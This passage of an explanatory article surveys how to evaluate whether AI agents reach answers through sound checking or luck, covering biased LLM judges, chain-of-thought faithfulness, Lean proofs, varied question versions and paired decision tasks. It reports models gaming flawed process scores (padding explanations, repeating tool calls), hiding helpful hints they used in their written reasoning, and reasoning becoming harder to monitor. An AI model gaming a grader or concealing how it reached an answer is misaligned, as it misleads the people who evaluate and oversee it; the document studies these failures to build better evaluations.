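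Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own answer as the certified one. Flagging fell by 65.9 points compared with the true reference (interval 60.2 to 71.1), and by 38.9 points compared with no reference at all. In 177 cases, a judge working without the answer had named the exact first false step, but in 98 of those it passed the solution when given a false reference that matched the solution's answer. In the reverse test, giving judges a wrong reference answer for a clean solution raised flagging by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step inside the derivation, although the labels showed no error there.

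Stronger judges were also vulnerable to this. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong solutions without the answer, the best result of the eight judges, but only 19% with it. The same problem can arise by accident. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a stored answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that reproduces such an answer gets the point, and a judge that relies on the reference will probably approve its reasoning too.

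### Finding errors and finding luck

When it wasn't given the answer, Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 4% of the clean solutions. But its published rates imply that it caught at most about half of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

Only two of those 24 reached the right answer without a valid argument. Of the other 22, eight had an error in an exploratory branch or one that the model repaired before concluding, seven contained a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. One of the two lucky answers was to a question that asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls. In the other case, the model had to count the eigenvalues of an equation that lie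 below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as identical, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both fall below 14 and the count was right.

A perfect error detector would therefore have flagged 24 right answers to find two lucky ones. It would also have missed some kinds of luck, because the labelling rules did not count an unsupported but plausible claim as an error. If a model guessed a formula and happened to be right, its answer could be labelled error-free. This is one reason the rate of lucky answers, two in 154 right answers, is so far below the hacking rates Ren and colleagues reported for the same three models.

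### Judges that can work out the answer

Withholding the reference answer doesn't help much if the judge can solve the problem itself. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They left out a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

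GPT-5 detected 51.6% of the flaws, and Fable 5, again the best, detected 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well, every model detected at least 97.4%. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution gave the correct answer, 20 trucks, but justified it with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

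The judges' reasoning suggests why they accepted faulty solutions with correct answers. They often solved the problem first, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. In open models, Sun and colleagues also replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. This changed many of the verdicts, so the answer was directly influencing the grade.

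A solution with a missing step may still come from a sound process, so the 83.4% does not measure how often lucky answers are detected. People also struggled to spot missing steps, performing close to chance. Overall, 195 people noticed 74.5% of the flaws, although they graded only the easier problems.

Another precaution is to hide the model's answer from the judge and ask which answer the reasoning supports. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 65,000 answers to multiple-choice questions in six languages. The reasoning failed to support the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English cases and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones, depending on the model. These rates probably miss some lucky answers, because a judge that knows the right option can choose it regardless of the reasoning. The judge also agreed with people on only 15 of 24 test cases, so the difference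 between languages is more informative than the rates.

Research agents produce longer traces, often with no single right answer for the judge to check against. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted one fault at a time in such traces and in the final reports. Fourteen judge models scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded when they scored the original higher. The best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the report.

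A success rate below 50% is not necessarily worse than chance, because ties count as failures and a judge scoring a long trace on a short scale will produce many ties. But a tie still means that the judge's score did not reflect the fault. Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Judging the whole trace at once was still better for noticing that an agent had drifted off topic.

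Human readers also have trouble with long traces. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as repetitive and poorly structured, and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. Self-correction therefore makes a trace harder to judge, even though a process grader should reward it.

### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

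*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls a reasoning step *faithful* in the mechanistic sense if its content reflects the internal computation that produces the model's output. Neither faithfulness nor validity implies the other. If a model recalls an answer from training and then writes out a valid derivation, the derivation does not show where the answer came from.

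Researchers can't directly observe how a model computes its answer, so they usually test indirectly whether its written reasoning is faithful to that computation. They may add a hint to the question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. They may also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword a step, and check whether the final answer changes. If the model gives the same answer however they change its written steps, those steps probably did not produce it.

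*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young (2026) of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models' faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites an experiment in which training on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

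*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint can lead a model to a right answer it has not worked out, and a judge reading these traces would have seen almost no sign that this had happened.

Some judges do not see the original reasoning. Companies may show outsiders only a summary, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* points out that a summary can leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction. An agent that caught its own mistake could then look the same as one that never made it. There may also be little reasoning to summarise, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

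A valid proof shows that an answer is right even if the model reached it another way, so faithfulness matters less to someone who only wants to check that answer. Predicting the model's next answer requires knowing which method it used, and an unfaithful trace can be free of errors without showing that method.

### Scoring only the most confident reasoning

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a process score for ordinary benchmarks. They argue that the quality of a model's reasoning matters most in its most confident outputs, because people usually act on those. They sample 16 solutions for each question and measure a solution's confidence as the average probability the model gave to the least likely 10% of its tokens. They then rank all of the model's solutions on a benchmark by confidence and keep the top K%, normally 10%.

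GPT-4o-mini then rates a sample of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. ("Faithfulness" here means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, as far as a reader can tell.) If s_d(r) is the rating of solution r on dimension d, its reasoning score is

R(r) = ¼ × Σ (s_d(r) − 1) / 4,

summed over the four dimensions. The Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) is the average over the set S_K of rated solutions from the top K%:

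FRS_K = (1/|S_K|) × Σ R(r).

For instance, ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 5 give a solution a score of 13/16, or 0.81. Pathak and colleagues multiply the results by 100.

They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The averages for five of them show how far the score can depart from accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | FRS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 69.7 |
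| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2% | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9% | 79.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.8% | 26.3 |

Across all nine models, the rankings by FRS and by accuracy have a rank correlation of only about 0.15, calculated from the published averages, so FRS clearly measures something other than accuracy.

FRS also predicts results on other benchmarks to some extent. A model's FRS on one benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.416 with its accuracy on another, and of 0.403 with its reasoning score there. Averaging FRS over five benchmarks to predict FRS on the sixth gave a correlation of 0.712, which fell to 0.495 without the two DeepSeek models, which share a training process. The correlation was positive for all six benchmarks, but with seven models, one of that size could easily be chance on any single benchmark. The main results also don't show how well accuracy on one benchmark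 predicts accuracy on the others. If it predicts just as well, FRS has no advantage as a forecast.

The extra information in FRS is harder to interpret. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on 79.3% of its most confident solutions, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but scored almost 19 points lower on FRS. Many of its confident solutions had brief working followed by repetitive text, which raised the confidence measure and lowered the ratings. A low FRS can therefore reflect repetition after a correct solution, which is a fault but does not mean the answer was lucky.

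Two scorers can also disagree about the same reasoning. Pathak and colleagues compared their ratings with those of a process reward model, a model trained to score individual steps. The correlation was 0.15 across all solutions and 0.78 across the confident ones. So for most solutions, at least one of the two scores was a poor measure of whether the steps were sound.

GPT-4o-mini has the reference answer when it rates a solution, so the bias that Yeadon and colleagues found may affect FRS too. The filter also removes low-confidence solutions, where Pathak and colleagues expect most coincidental right answers to be. FRS may be a useful measure of the reasoning a user is likely to see, but it cannot show how much of a model's accuracy is luck.

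### Right grids and wrong rules

ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles, separates understanding from execution more naturally. The solver looks at example pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a model attempted every puzzle three times, and a judge model scored its understanding from the written reasoning alone. The understanding score did not match the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 evaluations.

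The 38% figure counts wrong grids that followed sound reasoning as well as lucky answers, so it is not a rate of lucky answers alone. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* documents similar errors on one group of logic problems, where all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers came after correct steps. The 38% also includes the judge's mistakes. Even if understanding always matched correctness, a judge that misread one trace in five would report a 20% mismatch.

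*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives a more useful breakdown of the same puzzles, based on whether the rule that OpenAI's o3 stated was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. With the grids written as text and tools available, 72.7% of o3's correct grids (at medium reasoning effort) came with the intended rule, 20.9% with an unintended rule and 6.3% with a wrong one. With images and no tools, the shares were 55.6%, 11.1% and 33.3%, and 28.9% of the incorrect grids came with the intended rule.

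Accuracy doesn't capture any of this. An unintended rule is also easier to act on than a low mark for understanding, because anyone can apply the rule to a new grid and see whether it fails. The same test would help show whether o3 actually used the rule it stated.

### Checking actions instead of arguments

A recorded action requires less interpretation than a written argument. Cao and colleagues could check customer service agents' claims against the tool records, which show whether a call took place regardless of whether the agent's account is faithful.

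In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence at a simulated support desk. He made 300 faulty runs by copying correct runs and planting a single fault in each copy, such as a refund without an eligibility check, then mixed them with 100 clean runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged.

A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the kind. It could not have detected them, because its input was identical to that of the clean runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. This judge scored zero on these faults.

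When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always flagged one of these promises, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs.

Those results come from a simple, scripted setting, and 100 clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half the judge's flags could be wrong. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every clean run.

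*Time to REFLECT* offers some evidence from longer traces that judges do worse on reasoning faults than on tool-use faults. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53.0% of tool-use faults but only 19.3% of reasoning faults, and GPT-5.3-Codex on 54.5% and 26.4%. The pattern did not hold for GPT-OSS-120B, which was the best judge on reasoning faults but succeeded on only 27.3% of tool-use faults.

A judge can do better still if it can inspect the agent's surroundings as well as the log. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges decided whether agents had succeeded at 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. There were 516 trajectories. Some judges read only the text, while others could run searches, query the database or look at the screen. Performance is given as F1, which combines the share of successes that a judge finds with the share of its "success" verdicts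 that are right:

| Judge | Text only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

A judge that called every run a success would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. The file and database tasks were roughly balanced, and DeepSeek scored 60.3 and 66.3 on them from text alone, compared with 72.6 and 72.7 with tools. More reasoning did not reliably make up for not checking with tools, as GPT-5-mini scored lower at high reasoning effort than at medium.

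AJ-Bench labels record whether the task succeeded, so a judge that passes a lucky success agrees with the label. Better access to the evidence makes outcome grading more accurate, but it helps with process grading only if someone has specified which actions a sound process requires.

Ordinary code can check some of those requirements. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four kinds, with no false alarms on the clean runs. It missed every fault of the other two kinds because no rule covered them. In one, the agent invented a promise, and in the other, it looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the expected sequence of calls. This rule caught all 50 missing policy checks, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original checker had passed.

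A log does not record why an agent acted. It can show that the agent read the refund policy before paying, but not whether the agent would have paid the same amount under a different policy.

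## What a process-aware evaluation has to record and test

Process grading needs a log, a set of rules and usually a judge, any of which can be faulty. So a developer could reasonably decide to grade only the result and leave the method to the agent.

### The case for grading results alone

Anthropic says in its guide to evaluating agents that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers found it "too rigid" to check for particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks.

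The problems with process scores described in earlier sections give this advice some support. AgentLens gave a low score to a sound but unusual repair, a checklist penalised GPT-4.1 for adding five small numbers without a code interpreter, and LLM judges reported errors in many physics solutions that had none. Customers also have little reason to care how an agent made a correct booking.

Outcome graders make mistakes too, but developers can often fix them and rerun the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were random and so impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic tells developers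 to read transcripts regularly to find such faults, so a record of the process is useful even when only the outcome is graded.

Anthropic's advice also has exceptions. Its sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less, and send a confirmation. If the agent skips the identity check but happens to be talking to the right person, the final records won't reveal the mistake. It makes sense to require a step when someone is entitled to it or when graders cannot tell from the result whether the work was sound, but otherwise grading the outcome is enough.

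### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest case for outcome grading is a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms in use. The theorem is then proved even if the model found the proof by guessing or after thousands of failures.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45% of them included Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what a reader still has to check before relying on such code.

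An evaluation first has to check whether the formal statement matches the claim. For example, someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof. The greater danger is a true statement that has a valid proof but differs from the paper's claim.

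In the OpenAI release, 290 results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A program that only counted successful compilations would have given these papers full credit.

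Some statements are hard to check because they rest on so many definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to a Xena Project post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false.

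The other checks are more mechanical. Someone has to compile the code and confirm that it uses only accepted axioms, and should preferably run it through a second kernel in case the first has a bug. Compiling can require a powerful machine. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the post's author could compile it only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

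Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the same questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Checking a Lean proof also does not check the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but it does not weaken the theorem if the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result concerns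 all possible texts, so it does not prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

A benchmark can avoid most of these difficulties if experts write the formal statements in advance and the agent supplies only the proofs. The experts then have to check each question once, and a computer can check every answer.

### The same question with new numbers

Few tasks allow a proof, but evaluators can make lucky passes rare by requiring a model to answer several independent versions of each question correctly. If each guess has probability g of being right, the probability of guessing right on all m versions is gᵐ. With four options and five versions, that is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

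In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues built RV-BENCH on this principle. They wrote 230 small programs, half based on problems from the MATH benchmark and half on mathematical coding problems from LeetCode. Each program picks new values, computes the answer and prints the question. For example, one original problem is to find a cosine in a right triangle with sides of 10 and 24, and its program changes the two lengths. They generated five versions of every question, 1,150 in all, and kept the difficulty similar by hand.

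They report ordinary accuracy and also *group accuracy*, the share of questions for which a model gets all five versions right. These are the results for four of the 33 models, all of which date from early 2025 or before:

| Model and source | Original questions | New versions | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini, MATH | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
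| GPT-4o, MATH | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, LeetCode | 80.0% | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| o3-mini, LeetCode | 82.6% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, LeetCode | 61.7% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LeetCode | 33.0% | 27.1% | 7.0% |

If GPT-4o had a 76.7% chance of solving each version of a MATH question, independent of the others, it would get all five versions right 27% of the time (0.767⁵). It actually got all five right 57.4% of the time, so it can solve some kinds of question reliably and others rarely.

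Every model scored about 4 to 18 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original questions in training. That is plausible, but flaws in the benchmark may also explain part of the drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each solved seven original MATH problems but failed at least four of the five new versions of each. DeepSeek-R1's seven problems account for at least 28 of its 43 errors. Memorization could produce this pattern, but so could a faulty program, or a grader that requires an exact text match and marks a fraction wrong when the stored answer is a decimal.

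Testing a problem with new values exposes an unsound shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of them. Crossing out matching digits, for example, would soon fail on random fractions. A numerical search that works for any values would rightly pass every version, because its answers don't depend on luck.

Group accuracy has the same drawback as pass^k: it penalises an agent that is sound but unreliable, and it gives no credit for checking.

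### Pairs that need opposite decisions

Changing the numbers tests whether a method generalises. It is less useful for detecting a fixed habit, such as always finishing the task, if that habit is right in every version. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses paired tasks in which the same step calls for opposite decisions. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a method for improving industrial processes.

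In one kind of task, an agent analyses factory measurements. Before comparing products, it has to establish that the measuring gauge is good enough. It may continue only if the gauge accounts for at most 30% of the variation and can distinguish at least five categories. The task has two versions, and the data meet these conditions only in the first. The agent should continue in the first version (a GO decision) and stop or change course in the second (NO-GO). The instructions do not state which check will fail. An agent that always continues gets only the first version right, and one that tosses a coin for each version gets both right a quarter of the time.

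The benchmark has 97 tasks, with 40 decision points that appear in both forms. Thirteen recent models made the right GO decision 92% of the time on average and the right NO-GO decision 19% of the time. No model got more than seven of the 40 decision points right in all their versions.

Most of these models could do the statistics. In 272 NO-GO decisions, the agent reported a diagnostic value that the grader confirmed, but it took the correct route in only 71. In 174 of the other 201, the failed diagnostic appears in the log before the analysis it ruled out. These failures would not have appeared in a benchmark with only GO tasks.

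The 19% figure depends on a strict rule that counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Quality-control experts read reports from 32 wrong NO-GO routes. In 17, the agent relied on invalid evidence. In the other 15, it withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. Under the experts' criteria, accuracy rose from 17% to 50% on the audited NO-GO decisions and fell from 90% to 75% on the GO decisions. The experts' figures are more relevant to a factory manager who will act on the report, although the log shows the more general failure to act on a diagnostic.

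The pairs are also useful for testing a remedy. Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task. The GO column below covers all 248 GO decisions, not only the paired ones:

| Agent | NO-GO right, before → after permission | GO right, before → after permission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
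| Claude Opus 5 | 17% → 25% | 78% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

Astra also became more reluctant to continue on GO tasks, where it should have continued. An evaluation with only NO-GO tasks would have missed this, and Astra would seem to have nearly solved the problem. In a smaller experiment, stating the statistical rules explicitly raised DeepSeek's NO-GO accuracy by 25 points with almost no loss on GO decisions, but it lowered Astra's GO accuracy by 42 points.

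NO-GO accuracy is not low in every field. On 16 genetics tasks with clearly stated rules, three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 NO-GO decisions correctly. When the instructions gave the thresholds but not the consequences of failing them, first-attempt accuracy fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24.

### What to record, and what it costs

An evaluation that is meant to distinguish checking from luck has seven requirements, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

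*A complete action log* shows whether the agent ran the check it claims to have run. It should contain every command and tool result, the time of each, and enough of the files to restore an earlier state. The main difficulty is length. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of logs that averaged about 83,000 characters, with the longest at 361,000. Phan and colleagues shortened each log to at most 50,000 characters and sent it to a judge once. With GPT-5-mini as judge, this cost about 0.6 cents per log, compared with 3.4 cents for a method that calls the judge several times. The single-call method also located failures more accurately. However, all the logs came from failed runs, so the study does not show how often the judge would flag a sound one.

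*Grades for intermediate states* show whether the agent's first complete answer was already right, which the final score cannot show. Replaying terminal sessions is one way to get these grades. Someone must decide which state counts as the first complete answer, and a grader must be able to mark it. This is easy when the answer is a program and much harder when it is a literature review.

*Planted errors* give every agent the same mistake to find, whereas stronger agents' own mistakes are probably harder to find. But planted errors take time to write and may not resemble the mistakes agents make. The evaluation also needs correct drafts, or an agent that reports an error every time will get full marks. Similarly, when Anthropic tested web search, the team added questions that the model should answer from memory, because a test with only questions that need a search would favour a model that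 searches for almost everything.

*Accepting several routes* keeps the evaluation from penalising a good solution for being unusual. The rules usually need to specify only what must happen before an important action, such as reading the refund policy before issuing a refund, and can leave the rest of the order open. People must review sound runs that break the rules and revise the rules when necessary, although looser rules will also accept more poor runs.

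*Changed versions* of a question expose answers that depend on the original wording, numbers or options. Using five versions takes five times as many runs, and evaluators have to keep the versions equally difficult. If a model could pass by always making the same decision, at least one version should require the opposite decision.

Where code cannot decide, an evaluation needs *judges tested against experts*. The test set should include many right answers with flawed reasoning, because judges miss those most often, and the results should show missed flaws and false alarms separately. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown". Experts are expensive, especially if two read each case to measure how often they agree. Simple rules alone are a poor substitute. In Phan and colleagues' study, they detected 57% of the failed runs in one set and 31%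 in the other.

Reporting outcome and process scores separately prevents a run that followed a good process but failed from being mistaken for a success. The two scores can be almost unrelated. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, process scores had average rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.19 with the quality of the final result under three alternative weightings. Reporting both scores makes it harder to produce a single ranking, and developers may have to choose between an agent with better results and one with a better process.

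### Training on the process score

A process score becomes less trustworthy once developers train agents to raise it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could calculate the true quality of an explanation exactly. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model has to cite the features that determined the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out which features mattered in each case.

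One study scored explanations from 0 to 1, with penalties for citing irrelevant features and omitting relevant ones. Training a model on this exact score raised its average from 0.731 to 0.871 on policies it had not seen. The study then trained the same model on a flawed score that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when three determined the result. The flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

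Rewarding only the decision did not help either. The model already got almost every decision right, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted much of this by testing the scores on pairs of explanations before training. The outcome score ranked the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency score ranked it higher 20.8% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the sufficiency score did harm in all ten comparisons, but the amount varied widely and in three was small enough to be due to chance.

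Most tasks have no exact process score, so developers use LLM judges. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers. They added a judge's score for each turn to the reward for the finished work:

training signal = outcome signal + λ × process signal.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the model at first used its tools better and inspected more of the footage. Later it reasoned excessively and repeated tool calls. Its process score kept rising, but it finished fewer tasks and its outcome score fell. Zhao and colleagues then reduced λ to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. This preserved the early gains, and the final outcome score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the advantage came from the longest tasks, where LLM judges also supply the outcome score,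 so part of it may reflect the judges' preferences.

Another precaution is to count the process score only when the answer is right. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent received a small reward for correct formatting whether or not its answer was right. Its formatting improved steadily while its accuracy stalled. When the agent received the formatting reward only for correct answers, both improved. *HaPRL* (2026) applies the same condition to a judge's score for how well an agent gathered visual evidence. A lucky correct answer can then score lower than a well-supported one, and a wrong answer scores nothing.

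This condition stops an agent from earning points for failed runs that look tidy, but it also gives no credit for sound work that ends in a wrong answer. The process judge receives only trajectories with right answers, where LLM judges are most likely to overlook bad reasoning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a less drastic method for scientific agents. The outcome determines whether the agent solved the task. A process weight determines how much credit each step receives when the run earns a positive signal, but does not change the penalties for failed runs.

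Developers who train an agent on process scores should evaluate it with judges, planted errors and question versions that were not used in training. An agent trained on a checklist may have learned to check its work, or it may have learned what the checklist rewards, and scoring it on the same checklist can't show which. Instructions alone can also cause this problem. When *GRACE-DS* told agents to maximise the process score, the score rose slightly at most, and the agents did worse on hidden tests of their final work.

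### An evaluation for Agents A and B

A fairly small evaluation could distinguish the two agents from the opening example, which both score 70%. Agent A gets 40% of its first drafts right, detects three quarters of its errors and repairs two thirds of the errors it detects. Agent B can answer 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest.

Take 200 four-option questions whose numbers a program can change. Each agent attempts every question five times, each time in a fresh container:

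1. The original question.
2. The original question without the four options.
3. The question with new numbers and reshuffled options.
4. The original question with a complete draft solution that contains a planted error.
5. The original question with a correct draft solution.

The software logs every action and saves every version of the answer. The agent can tick a box to report an error it has found but cannot fix, and ticking the box does not affect its score. Ordinary code grades the first complete answer and the last one. If the agent changes a wrong answer or ticks the box for one, the code counts the error as detected. It counts the same behaviour on a right answer as a false alarm.

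The expected results depend on what it means for B to know an answer. It may know how to solve the question, or it may remember only the answer to the original version. The table assumes that A handles planted errors as well as its own, that A's drafts do not rely on the options, and that B submits any draft it receives:

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B, knows methods | Agent B, remembers answers |
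|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions right at the end | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| First complete answers right | 80 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Wrong first answers detected | 90 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Detected errors repaired | 60 of 90 | None detected | None detected |
| Right without the options | 140 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Right with new numbers | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
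| Right after a planted error | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Right after a correct draft | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The first row, the ordinary benchmark score, is the only one of the first three that cannot distinguish A from B. Removing the answer options eliminates B's 20 lucky answers. Changing the numbers shows whether B can apply the methods or has only memorized answers.

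The test needs correct drafts because a model could score well on the planted errors without checking the drafts. If B ignored the drafts and answered the questions itself, it would get 140 right after a planted error, more than A. But it would also get only 140 right after a correct draft, replacing 60 correct answers with wrong ones.

Two hundred questions are plenty for measuring detection. A's rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points, and B's rate is zero. But 200 questions are too few to compare the agents reliably when no options are given. The expected difference is 10 points with a standard error of nearly 5, and reducing that error to 2 would take about 1,000 questions.

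The evaluation needs 1,000 runs per agent, plus the work of writing the programs and drafts. It needs no LLM judge for the main results, but people should read a sample of the logs to confirm that the first saved answer was complete and that the agent changed wrong answers because of a check. Otherwise, an agent that changes answers at random would receive credit for detecting errors.

Evaluators can also put the results into the formula from the opening section. The first answers give c, the share of correct candidates, and the agent's later changes give its rates of spoiling, detection and repair. If the formula did not reproduce a real agent's final score from these measurements, some of the agent's corrections would have come from a source the evaluation had not recorded, and evaluators could look for them in the logs.
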